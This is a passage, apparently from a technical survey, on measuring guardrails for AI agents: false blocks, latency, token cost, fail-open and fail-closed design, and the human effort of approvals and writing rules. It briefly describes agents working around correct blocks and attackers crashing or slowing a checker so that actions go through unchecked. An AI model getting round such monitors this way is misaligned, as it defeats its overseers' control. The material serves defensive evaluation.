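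Tool-Guard's record of no wrongly blocked calls is impressive, but it partly follows from how the rules were made. Its designers wrote them for this shop, then replayed every authorised action in the benchmark to make sure that none was blocked. The 207 conversations are also nine versions of 23 tasks, with different names and orders. If all versions of a task behave alike, there are only 23 independent cases, too few to rule out a true rate of 12 percent for new kinds of task. A shop that wrote its own rules would need to test them on requests that the rule writers had not seen.

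Because Tool-Guard ignores the conversation, it also misses some violations. It allows a password-reset link to go to an email address on file, even if the customer has just said they have lost access to that inbox.

### What happens after a block

The harm from a false block depends on what the guardrail does next. It can end the run, ask the user, or tell the agent why it blocked the call so that the agent can try another way.

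Ending the run is the most disruptive response to a blocked call. With a false-block rate of 0.4 percent and 50 checked calls per task, it would lose about 18 percent of tasks. Asking the user can save the task, but it requires somebody to be there to answer, which defeats the purpose of leaving an agent to work overnight.

If the guardrail gives a reason for blocking a call, the agent may recover without help. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of Auto-review's denials. In their snapshot, Codex recovered from four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Asking for approval every time would have meant 720 interruptions. If an agent recovered from half of its false blocks, the share of 50-call tasks with a false block it couldn't get past would fall from 18 to about 10 percent.

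That recovery rate covers all denials, including correct ones, and may not apply to other kinds of work. A coding agent can often reach the same result with a different command, but there may be only one authorised way to pay a refund. In 101 of TACT-Bench's honest conversations across six agents, Policy-Guard never approved an authorised call. Of those 101 conversations, 100 failed, even though every block came with an explanation and a suggested next step.

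When an agent's retry succeeds after a correct block, the agent may have found a harmless alternative, or it may have done the same forbidden thing in a less obvious way. Anthropic tells the agent in its denial message not to work around the block, and OpenAI monitors for attempts to trick the reviewer. An evaluator should read what the agent did after the block before counting the retry as a success.

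Both products stop an agent that keeps getting denials. Auto mode hands control to the user after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, or ends the run if there is no user interface. This limits what a hijacked agent can try, but false blocks also count towards the limit. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 5,000 checked calls would have 20 false denials on average. Three false denials in a row are more likely than if each error were independent, because an agent with only one way to complete its task may repeat the same legitimate call, as the agent did with the refund.

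Comparisons of checkers should use the same response to a block for every checker. Otherwise, a checker with more false blocks could appear less disruptive just because it explains them better. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, keeps the response the same for every system it tests outside Claude Code. Only the approval step changes, and after each block the software undoes the command and gives the agent the reason.

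### Deciding whether a block was wrong

A false-block rate is only as accurate as the labels that mark which calls were legitimate. The simplest labeling method is to count a call as legitimate if the user approved it. OpenAI used this method to measure Auto-review's 99.1 percent approval rate.

User approval is an imperfect standard for judging whether a call was safe, because people also approve dangerous calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode caught 89 percent. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still, the gap is large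 enough to cast doubt on approval as proof that a call was safe.

When user approval is the standard, a guardrail gets a worse score for correctly blocking a dangerous request that the user approved. Suppose users approved 10,000 requests, 20 of which were dangerous. The guardrail blocks 18 of the dangerous requests and 72 of the 9,980 legitimate ones. Measured against user approval, its false-block rate is 90 ÷ 10,000, or 0.90 percent, but the true rate is 72 ÷ 9,980, or 0.72 percent.

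It is better to judge each call against what the user asked for and what the organisation's policy allows. TACT-Bench does this automatically from its lists of authorised calls. Across all six agents, Policy-Guard blocked 374 calls in honest conversations:

| Blocked call | Number |
|---|---|
| Not authorised: used a tool the task forbids | 21 |
| Not authorised: used another tool or the wrong details | 31 |
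| Authorised, and approved later in the conversation | 175 |
| Authorised, but never approved | 147 |

In the third group, which is the hardest to judge, the agent requested the right action, but the checker held it until a step on the checklist was complete, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. If the policy requires that step first, the block was correct. The share of blocks that were wrong is 86 percent if all 175 of these calls count as false blocks, and 39 percent if none do. Evaluators should decide in writing how to count delayed calls before labelling begins, and report them separately.

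Real traffic has no list of authorised calls, so people have to label it. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a useful procedure from software testing. Engineers sorted 600 warnings from automatically generated tests, with one engineer assessing each warning and another checking the assessment. When a warning seemed to point to a real fault, they asked the author of the code. For an agent's blocked call, the equivalent is to ask the user who set the task or the owner of the system the call would have changed.

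Labellers need to see the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the exact call. They should not know whether the guardrail blocked the call, so the evaluator should mix blocked calls with allowed ones. Blocks are rare, so an evaluator can usually label all of them and add a random sample of allowed calls. The sample may also include dangerous calls that the guardrail missed, but dangerous calls are so rare that a small sample will probably contain none.

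Labelling with a language model is faster but can add errors. The Mozilla.ai post tested FlowJudge, a small model designed to grade text against written criteria, on whether an agent's tool calls were correct. FlowJudge's answers changed between runs on the same calls, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, it found that a correct call met every criterion but still marked it down. FlowJudge was not built for this task, and a stronger model would probably do better.

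Purpose-built automatic checks can fail too. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of how four coding agents treat a file of rules, blind human reviewers rejected all 31 of the automatic checker's raw findings as false alarms. An evaluator can still use automatic labels to sort a large log if people check a random sample of the calls under each label, including those marked as correctly blocked.

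## Measuring added time and computing cost

A guardrail's checks delay the agent and cost money to run, even if they never block a legitimate call. The delay depends on when each check runs, how many checks a task needs, and how long the slowest ones take. The cost depends mainly on how much text the checking models read and write.

### When the check runs

A check that runs before an action delays the agent for as long as the check takes, because the software cannot run the tool call until the check finishes. StepGuard and AgentBouncer both work this way.

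Running the check in parallel with other work can avoid some or all of the delay. For example, the software could send a tool result to the agent's model and the scanner at the same time, then hold the model's next tool call until the scan finishes. If the model needs 3 seconds to produce that call, a 0.6-second scan adds no delay and a 5-second scan adds 2 seconds. However, the software has to throw away the model's work whenever the scan finds an injection.

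A check that runs after the agent acts need not delay it, but may come too late. AgentSentinel reviews operating-system events after they happen and kills the process if one looks unsafe. In the *AgentBouncer* tests, 24 attacks still had their full effect. AgentSentinel also made 63.7 model calls per task and added 356 percent to the running time, so the agent evidently still had to wait for many of those calls.

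AgentRedGuard, the detector from *AgentRedBench*, has to clear each tool result before the agent's model reads it, so every scan delays the next step and the final answer. *AgentRedBench* claims that users do not perceive this delay because scanning is "off the user's interactive-turn latency path". This is wrong for a user who is waiting for the agent to finish, but it would hold for an agent that works in the background or scans in parallel.

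AgentRedGuard's median delay is 39 milliseconds on one core of an Apple processor, so ten tool results add about 0.4 seconds. Long results take longer because the detector reads at most 512 tokens at a time. A 5,000-token web page would need about ten passes. Processing results in batches of 32 saves money on a busy server by cutting the average computing time to about 20 milliseconds per result, but each result arrives later because the whole batch takes about 0.64 seconds.

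### Calculating the delay per task

For checks that the agent has to wait for, the added time per task is

checks per task × mean delay per check + extra steps × mean time per step

The extra steps are those the agent takes because the guardrail blocked something. In *StepGuard*, the checker takes 599.9 milliseconds per call and examines every call, of which there are 4.22 per AgentDojo task:

0.5999 × 4.22 = 2.53 seconds

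The time spent on checks is 7.24 percent of the task's total time, so the whole task must take about 35 seconds. Without the checks, the same steps would take about 32.4 seconds, so the checks make the run 7.8 percent longer. The gap between the two percentages grows for slower guardrails. For example, checks that take up half of the total time make the run 100 percent longer.

In the same experiment, ShieldAgent, a rival checker, took 896.3 milliseconds per call, about 1.5 times as long as StepGuard. Its checks took 5.25 seconds per task, more than twice as long, because the agent also made more calls, 5.86 per task instead of 4.22. The published shares imply that a whole task took about 44 seconds with ShieldAgent and 35 with StepGuard. The checks account for less than 3 seconds of that 9-second difference. The agent spent the other 6 on its own work, probably because ShieldAgent blocked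 more calls and the agent had to try again. In a separate test, ShieldAgent misjudged more than half of the safe actions.

Whether false blocks or checks cause more delay depends on the false-block rate. Suppose a task has 50 checks of 0.6 seconds each, for a total of 30 seconds, and each false block adds an 8-second step and another check. At the 0.4 percent rate Anthropic reports for auto mode, a task has 0.2 false blocks on average, which add less than 2 seconds. At the 8.5 percent rate of its fast filter alone, a task has 4.25, which add about 37 seconds, more than the 50 checks take.

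### How slow the slowest checks are

Many papers report only a median or a mean delay. A median hides occasional long waits, which are common when a check calls a model on someone else's busy servers. Take 100 invented checks, of which 94 take 0.5 seconds, 4 take 2 seconds and 2 take 20 seconds:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 s |
| Mean | 0.95 s |
| 95th percentile | 2 s |
| 99th percentile | 20 s |

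The formula for the delay per task must use the mean time per check. Ten checks will add 9.5 seconds on average, almost twice the 5 seconds calculated from the median. The average still describes users' experience poorly, because most tasks have no 20-second check and a few have one or more. The chance that a task with ten checks has at least one 20-second check is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 percent.

Rare delays, like false blocks, affect more tasks as tasks get longer. With 50 independent checks, 39 percent of tasks include at least one check from the slowest 1 percent. An agent that works for hours will therefore regularly have delays at the 99th percentile, and will have delays at the 95th in almost every task. This hardly matters for AgentRedGuard, whose 95th percentile delay is only 72 milliseconds.

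A reliable estimate of 99th-percentile latency needs at least a thousand checks, so that about ten are slower than it. The evaluator should alternate guarded and unguarded runs, because a provider's speed varies during the day and that variation could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the guardrail.

### Published delays compared

The table uses five sets of tests. In one of them, *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) timed a guardrail that reruns the agent's pending step with an altered tool result to check whether the proposed action depends on text planted in that result. AttriGuard works similarly, and its designers also timed CaMeL and IPIGuard.

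| Guardrail | Benchmark | Hardware or model service | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRedGuard (small detector) | AgentRedBench | One Apple processor core | Not split | 39 ms per result |
| StepGuard (checker) | AgentDojo | Not stated | Not split | 2.53 s per task |
| AgentSpec (rules) | Software repair | Agent on GPT-5.6 Luna; rules need no model | Benign | 60 → 59 s |
| AgentBouncer (checker) | Software repair | GPT-5.6 Luna | Benign | 60 → 108 s |
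| AgentSentinel (monitor) | Software repair | GPT-5.6 Luna | Benign | +356% |
| AgentSentry (rerun) | AgentDojo | Qwen3-Max | Benign | 17.09 → 37.95 s |
| AttriGuard (rerun) | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacked | 11.48 → 32.40 s |
| IPIGuard (planned tool order) | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacked | 11.48 → 102.91 s |
| CaMeL (program written in advance) | AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacked | 11.48 → 165.47 s |

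Small detectors and rules add almost no time, model-based checkers add seconds or tens of seconds, and the two planning systems add a minute or more. Smaller differences between rows mean little unless the figures come from the same tests. The AttriGuard paper, for example, reports 32 seconds on Gemini and 41 on Llama 3.3 70B, while Zhang and colleagues measured 53 seconds on Qwen3-Max. They measured 50 seconds for AgentSentry on the same attacked runs, so the two guardrails are about equally fast.

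CaMeL's delay also depends heavily on the agent's model. CaMeL took 14 times as long as the unguarded agent on Gemini but 7 times as long on Llama, where it took 105 seconds. The guarded agent wrote 22,727 tokens per task on Gemini and 3,242 on Llama. A model reads its input largely in parallel but writes its output one token at a time, so long outputs are slow. For the same reason, a checker that answers only yes or no should be faster than one like StepGuard, which writes several sentences of analysis before each verdict.

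Multiplying the number of checks by the delay per check does not always account for all the time a guardrail adds. AgentBouncer calls its model 7.8 times per task at 3.3 seconds per call, which adds about 26 seconds, but the guarded run takes 48 seconds longer than the unguarded one. Some of the remaining 22 seconds may come from intercepting about 28,000 operating-system requests per task, since a delay of 0.8 milliseconds per request would be enough to explain the gap. An evaluator should therefore time the whole task and use the formula to estimate how much of the added time comes from the checks.

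### Why attacks and early stops distort percentages

An attack can lengthen the unguarded run, because the agent does the attacker's work as well as the user's. The guardrail's overhead then looks smaller as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues report these averages for AgentSentry:

| | Without | With | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign: time | 17.09 s | 37.95 s | 2.22 | 20.86 s |
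| Attacked: time | 26.37 s | 50.10 s | 1.90 | 23.73 s |
| Benign: tokens | 4,654 | 11,698 | 2.51 | 7,044 |
| Attacked: tokens | 13,797 | 27,480 | 1.99 | 13,683 |

Both of AgentSentry's overhead ratios are lower under attack than in benign runs, although it added more seconds and almost twice as many tokens under attack. The attacks account for only part of this difference. The benign runs cover all 97 AgentDojo tasks, whereas the attacked runs cover 560 office cases, which may involve longer texts.

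The AttriGuard figures show the effect on a single set of attacked cases. With Llama, the guarded agent used twice as many input tokens as the unguarded one, as expected because AttriGuard repeats the agent's steps. With Gemini, it used only 7 percent more. The attack succeeded against the unguarded Gemini agent in about a third of cases, and the agent used tokens carrying it out. AttriGuard prevented that extra use. This reduction occurs only during attacks, which are rare in ordinary use, so a buyer should budget from the benign figures.

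Ending tasks early also makes a guardrail look fast, as it did with Progent. One way to correct for this is to divide the average time by the share of tasks completed, which gives the running time spent per completed task. For Gemini under one of the attacks:

| Guardrail | Average time | Tasks completed | Time per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48 s | 33.2% | 35 s |
| PIGuard (detector) | 6.66 s | 11.0% | 61 s |
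| AttriGuard | 32.40 s | 52.8% | 61 s |

PIGuard appears to reduce running time by 42 percent, and AttriGuard appears to take almost five times as long as PIGuard. But the two take equally long per completed task.

The percentage a guardrail adds to cost also depends on how expensive the agent is. AgentBouncer added 38 percent, but to an agent that cost only USD 0.0095 per task. The same checks would add about 0.4 percent to an agent that cost USD 1 per task.

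### Counting model calls and tokens

The computation a guardrail adds depends partly on how often it calls a model. In the benign AgentSentry runs, model calls per task rose from 4.49 to 8.04. The 3.55 extra calls used 7,044 tokens, or nearly 2,000 each, while the unguarded agent used about 1,000 per call, so counting calls alone would have understated the added computation.

In *TACT-Bench*, Tool-Guard's fixed rules need no model calls, while Policy-Guard makes one call for each action that would change something. The customer-service agent requests about one such action per conversation, so Policy-Guard adds about one call, which is long because Policy-Guard has a lot to read. Retries add more calls, as with the refund that Policy-Guard blocked three times.

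Some guardrails that enforce rules with ordinary code still make many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent, which uses a language model to write its rules, increased the number of calls roughly 15-fold, but Wang, Li and colleagues measured only 4 percent more input tokens. A buyer comparing such figures needs to know how often the rule-writing model ran and whether the totals include its tokens.

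Published token counts often leave out the guardrail's own models. The AttriGuard comparison, for example, counts only the agent's tokens. It shows PromptArmor, which uses a separate language model to find and remove injections, cutting Gemini's input tokens by almost half. But the average time rose from 11 to 21 seconds because the agent had to wait for the separate model.

The figures for CaMeL vary even more. Narisetty and colleagues report that its developers found it used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an unguarded agent. In the AttriGuard tests on Gemini, it used 10.6 times the input and 28 times the output. The AttriGuard tests were run under attack and on a different model, so both results could be correct, but a budget based on the developers' figures could be far too low.

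The wording of a ratio can also cause mistakes. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail against attacks hidden in the descriptions of an agent's tools. (It is also called Tool-Guard, but is unrelated to the rule checker of that name in TACT-Bench.) The paper describes the guardrail's token use both as a "1.5× token overhead" and as an increase of 0.5×. Both mean a total of 1.5 times the tokens used without the guardrail, but someone who saw only the first might expect 2.5 times.

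Blocking tool calls also raises the agent's own running cost. AgentSpec's rules cost nothing to run, but the agent cost 12 percent more with them, probably because they made about a quarter of its legitimate tool calls fail. A checker built on Meta's Llama Guard refused most legitimate calls in the same tests. It cost USD 0.0087 per task and raised the agent's own cost by more than that, from USD 0.0095 to USD 0.0202.

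### Caching decisions and prompts

A guardrail can avoid many model calls by reusing earlier decisions. Each software-repair task in the AgentBouncer tests produced about 28,000 requests to the operating system, most of them harmless, such as loading a shared library. A list of 60 standing permissions covered 96.7 percent of them, and decisions the model had made earlier in the same task covered another 3.3 percent, leaving 7.8 requests per task for the model. If the model had judged every request, the checks would have cost about USD 13 per task and taken more than a day.

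Cached decisions can be wrong when they are reused. AgentBouncer's model can approve a whole folder at once, and in one run it approved the system folder `/sys` because the agent had a good reason to read one file there. A malicious tool later read a different file in that folder without another check. The cache was responsible for 2 of the 36 successful attacks, a small loss of security for making the system usable. AgentBouncer discards cached decisions after each task because an action that is appropriate in one task may not be in the next.

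Prompt caching works differently. The guardrail still makes every call, but the model's provider charges less for the opening part of a prompt if it has recently processed the same text. This suits checkers that read a growing conversation before each action. Suppose there are 50 checks with an average of 20,000 input tokens, or 1 million in total, and that the price is USD 1 per million. Without caching, the input costs USD 1. If 95 percent of each prompt is cached and cached tokens cost a tenth as much, it costs

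0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.10 = USD 0.145

The saving depends on keeping the beginning of the prompt unchanged. A checker that puts the proposed action before the conversation would lose most of the saving. A guardrail that changes the agent's list of tools partway through a task may also make the agent's own prompts more expensive, since that list usually comes near the beginning. Evaluators should record cached and uncached input tokens separately.

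### Own hardware and prices in dollars

An organisation that runs the checking model itself pays for the machine whether or not it is busy:

Cost per check = hourly cost of the machine ÷ checks per hour

A machine that handles one check at a time, at 0.6 seconds each, can do 6,000 an hour. If the machine costs USD 2 an hour, each check costs USD 0.0003 at full use, but USD 0.007 if only 300 checks arrive in an hour. Heavier use lowers the cost per check but makes checks queue. In the simplest queueing model, where checks arrive at random and vary in length, the average delay is the time for one check divided by the share of time the machine is idle. At 80 percent use, a 0.6-second check therefore takes an average of 3 seconds, including the wait. Real servers can process several checks at once, which shortens the delay, but measuring it on an idle machine still underestimates it.

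A dollar figure needs a date and a model name. AgentBouncer's extra USD 0.0036 per task reflects the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in late 2026. Over 10,000 tasks, AgentBouncer adds USD 36 in fees at that price and 133 hours of agent running time.

Prices can also change while the computing stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging some users for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier still had to run, and Anthropic could start charging for it again, but an evaluation that recorded only dollars would make the guardrail look more efficient.

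Model calls and token counts are better long-term records than dollar figures because anyone can multiply them by current prices. As models get cheaper, an old dollar figure overstates the present cost, and the guardrail's share of that cost also changes if the checking model's price falls faster than the agent's. Token counts are still hard to compare across models, because models divide text into tokens differently and a newer model may write a longer analysis before it answers. The record should therefore name the exact models and list calls, uncached input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens separately for the agent and the guardrail.

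### When a check fails or takes too long

Every guardrail that calls a model needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when the model's answer doesn't arrive. The guardrail can fail open, which lets the action run unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks it. Policy-Guard in TACT-Bench fails open when the checking model returns an error.

With the invented delays from earlier, a 5-second limit would stop the 2 percent of checks that take 20 seconds before they reached a verdict. The mean delay would fall from 0.95 to 0.65 seconds. Failing open would let 2 percent of dangerous actions through unchecked. For a checker that catches 83 percent of dangerous actions, as auto mode does, the catch rate would drop to 0.98 × 83, or about 81 percent. Failing closed would avoid that drop but interrupt 18 percent of tasks with ten checks and 64 percent of those with 50.

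The loss of security from failing open is small only if the failures are unrelated to the attacks. An attacker may be able to cause failures, for instance by planting a text so long that the checker exceeds its limit. The guardrail would catch almost none of these attacks, however good the checker is. An adaptive attack on a guardrail that fails open should therefore include attempts to slow or crash the checker.

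A single retry removes most random failures. If the second attempt also has a 2 percent chance of running out of time, only 0.04 percent of checks fail twice, and the mean delay rises by about a hundredth of a second. If the agent fails closed, the share of ten-check tasks interrupted would drop from 18 to 0.4 percent. Retries are much less useful when the provider is overloaded or offline, because every check then fails for the same reason. An agent that fails closed then stops working until the service recovers, while one that fails open runs without a guardrail.

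When the checker fails, whether the guardrail should allow or block an action can depend on the action. An agent can usually read a public web page again, so little is lost either way. A payment or deletion is worth holding until the checker recovers or a person approves it. But reading isn't always harmless, because an unscanned tool result may contain an injection. If the guardrail lets such results through, it should at least block any later actions it can't check.

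Checks can also use up a tool's time limit. AgentBouncer pauses a tool while its model decides whether to allow a request, and the software-repair agent allowed each tool four minutes. At 3.3 seconds per decision, 73 decisions in a row would exceed that limit, and the tool would fail even if AgentBouncer allowed every request. An evaluator should test this by delaying the checker's answers, then disconnecting the checker, and recording how many tasks fail and how many dangerous actions get through.

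## Measuring the human work: approvals, policy writing and upkeep

A guardrail takes up two kinds of human time. Users answer its questions while the agent works, and somebody has to write its rules, correct its mistakes and re-test it after changes. Several studies have measured the first kind. There is little published evidence on the second, and most of it counts rules or lines of code instead of hours.

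### How carefully people answer prompts

A permission prompt shows the user an agent's proposed action and waits for a yes or no. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these prompts. It had reported 93 percent in its March account of auto mode.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are safe. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of prompts. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Designers should therefore not assume that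 someone who keeps clicking "allow" wants such actions approved automatically.

To measure attention, an evaluator has to include some prompts that people ought to refuse, as the research vendor in Anthropic's tester study did by swapping one prompt per session for a dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered, and the command never ran, whatever they decided. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands:

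| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6 percent of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers would have added little even as a second check, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

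Apart from Anthropic's interest in the result, the main limit is that the workspace was artificial, so 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often programmers refuse dangerous commands in their own projects. The comparison also leaves out false blocks.

People did better in a different setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a USD 25 lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of deciding:

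| Who decides | Prompts | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and the user decides the rest | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 129 s, with setup | 39.6% |

These participants blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they read plain-language descriptions instead of commands and answered at most 18 prompts. The unrequested actions also differed from the planted commands, and some were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed.

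The number of approval prompts is a poor measure of the time users spend on them. When a model handled some of the actions, the number of prompts fell by 44 percent but the total time fell by only 16 percent, because the average prompt took 12 seconds instead of 8. The model had probably removed the easy decisions. It also referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who still approved 46 percent of them.

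Letting users write their own rules didn't help. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was working. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, users approved 133 at the time. The group blocked significantly less than the people who reviewed every action, but it did not differ significantly from the model-assisted group after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Late recruits all went into the rules group, so the assignment was not fully random.

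### How users avoid prompts

Many users of coding agents get rid of approval prompts. One way is to create an allow-rule, which lets the agent run every command of a certain form without asking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

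Most of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow anything that starts with an interpreter such as `python`, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, even a perfect human reviewer would see at most 75 percent of them.

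OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues write that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with the checks turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) connects these habits to damage. Of 290 reports of agents harming users' files, 80 involved actions that ran after the user had turned prompts off, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. People tend to report only the cases that went wrong, so these numbers don't show how often bypassing prompts leads to harm.

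Automated review still checks the agent's actions but removes most of the prompts for human approval. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The two figures aren't comparable, since one counts stops and the other measures working time. Users with broad allow-rules already saw fewer prompts, so automated review removes fewer for them. Neither company reports how many minutes its users save.

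*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the only alternative to frequent prompts in commercial agents is often a model that reviews actions in the user's place, and the user has little or no say in how it decides. Research systems offer options between these two. The design in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) asked for approval 0.75 times per legitimate AgentDojo task on average, and the agent completed all 97 tasks. But the approvers were simulated, so the test measured the number of prompts and not the human effort.

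### What changes create work

Four kinds of change create most of the upkeep:

| What changes | Written rules | Sandbox settings | Trained detector | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Write and test rules for it | Open the files and sites it needs | Check its normal output for false alarms | Describe its risks and test |
| A new agent model | Replay old tasks, as the model may use other commands | Replay old tasks | Replay old tasks | Replay old tasks |
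| A new business rule | Edit the rules | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Edit the instructions |
| A new attack | Check whether a rule stops it, or add one | Check for exceptions it can use | Collect examples, retrain, reset the threshold | Revise the instructions and test |

A trained detector needs the least routine attention because it scans for planted instructions and doesn't encode the company's rules. It is also the hardest to correct because nobody can edit a single decision. The owner can exempt a source from scanning, change the threshold for all sources or retrain the detector.

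Changes in what an agent can or may do are easy to miss when its code and model stay the same. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) calls these changes "authority drift". Examples include a new tool that can write data, a password with wider access, or fewer required approvals. The paper proposes comparing the agent's permissions before each release and flagging such changes for review.

### The work behind written rules

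*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) needs less rule writing than most policy systems because a language model drafts and updates the rules. A logic solver checks whether each update permits anything new. Updates that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically, while any expansion needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of updates were expansions.

AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 steps, so that percentage works out to about 0.2 expansions to approve per task (3.5 × 0.06). In Progent's strictest mode, a person also reviews the first set of rules for every task, for a total of about 1.2 reviews per task. This mode reduced the attack success rate to zero. The more widely quoted rate of 1.0 percent comes from a mode that approves every expansion automatically and so takes no human time.

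The rules in *AgentSpec* (2025) take more work to write and maintain. For each rule, a developer specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what happens next. One rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything except a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. Somebody has to extend that list whenever the household gets a new plant pot or sink.

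A language model can do some of this work. Using the developers' own examples, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87 percent of new risky cases for a coding agent and 96 percent for the robot, but only 5 of 8 for a self-driving car. Rules may also need rewriting for a new agent. In an example from *AgentBouncer*, AgentSpec's hand-written rules missed a malicious tool that deleted a system password file and blocked seven legitimate calls.

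The shop agent in *TACT-Bench* has 33 tools. If the shop changes its refund policy, a programmer has to find and edit every affected check in Tool-Guard's code. Policy-Guard reads the policy text, so part of the update is just editing that text. But somebody also has to write and update a checklist for each tool, and the checklists brought little benefit on the strongest agent.

A few papers count how much people must write to set up a guardrail. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) needed 141 tests and rules for 149 fields to cover 24 sensitive actions, or about six tests and six fields per action. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), adding a spending limit for each agent to an existing team budget changed only two lines of policy and one line of supporting code. These counts leave out the time people spend deciding what the rules should be and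 checking that they work.

Policy writing may soon be the cheapest part of the human work. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent translate 607 rules from software projects' instruction files into a form the operating system can enforce, at a cost of 2.8 cents per rule. They estimate from typical pay that an engineer would cost about USD 11 per rule, but they didn't time any engineers.

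The rules still needed correcting. In a test of 38 rules, the system wrongly intervened in 18 of 76 permitted sequences of actions, 17 times because a rule was too broad. It also failed to correct 28 of 114 violations. When Zheng and colleagues gave the translating agent evidence from each of those failures, one round of revision fixed 26 of the 28. But they reran only those cases, so the result doesn't show whether the revised rules block more legitimate work. In real use, someone would also have to notice the failures before the agent could revise the rules.

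Even loosening a rule can break programs that used to work. *Agenra* (2026) describes a policy edit that widened one permission. Each permission still looked correct on its own and a trial run succeeded, but programs that did the same two actions in the opposite order stopped working. After every edit, the policy's owner should replay a varied set of legitimate tasks, including ones that seem unrelated to the change.

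The hours may also be spread over several departments. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), each tool's developers write its policy because they know the tool best, while a central security team sets the common categories and minimum restrictions. The security team also has to check the developers' policies, because the developers have a reason to make them too permissive. Counting only the security team's time would miss much of the work.

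### How many rules a product can enforce

Many teams already write security rules for their agents in plain language. Claude Code reads a project's instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, which may include rules such as "never commit secrets" or "do not run rails credentials". The agent usually tries to follow such instructions, but nothing forces it to. A built-in control, such as a permission rule or sandbox setting, blocks the action even if the agent attempts it.

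*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and found 870 security rules. Only 4.4 percent of the rules had a built-in control that could enforce them completely without extra code. Including partial matches raises the share to about 16 percent. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages and agreed closely on which rules had a match.

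A permission rule can block the `rails credentials` command because the command is always the same, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because no built-in control reads the contents of a commit. If a team allows `npm publish` only for official releases, a permission rule can block the command or ask for approval every time, but it can't check whether the command is for an official release.

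The study covers one product in August 2026, and most of the rules come from small, recent projects. Yan's search also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files. Some teams may enforce the others with their own scripts, which the study didn't examine. Still, a company that expects to turn its written rules into settings should plan for a lot of custom work.

The *ActPlane* figures look more favourable but measure something different. Zheng and colleagues judged 607 of 1,361 rules, or 45 percent, to be enforceable by their system. Their sample includes ordinary working rules, such as running the tests before committing, and they count rules as enforceable even if they need translation first. Of the rules whose violation a computer could observe, 74 percent depended on the project or the current task. "Run the full test suite", for instance, means a different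 command in each project, so a vendor can't supply one rule for everyone.

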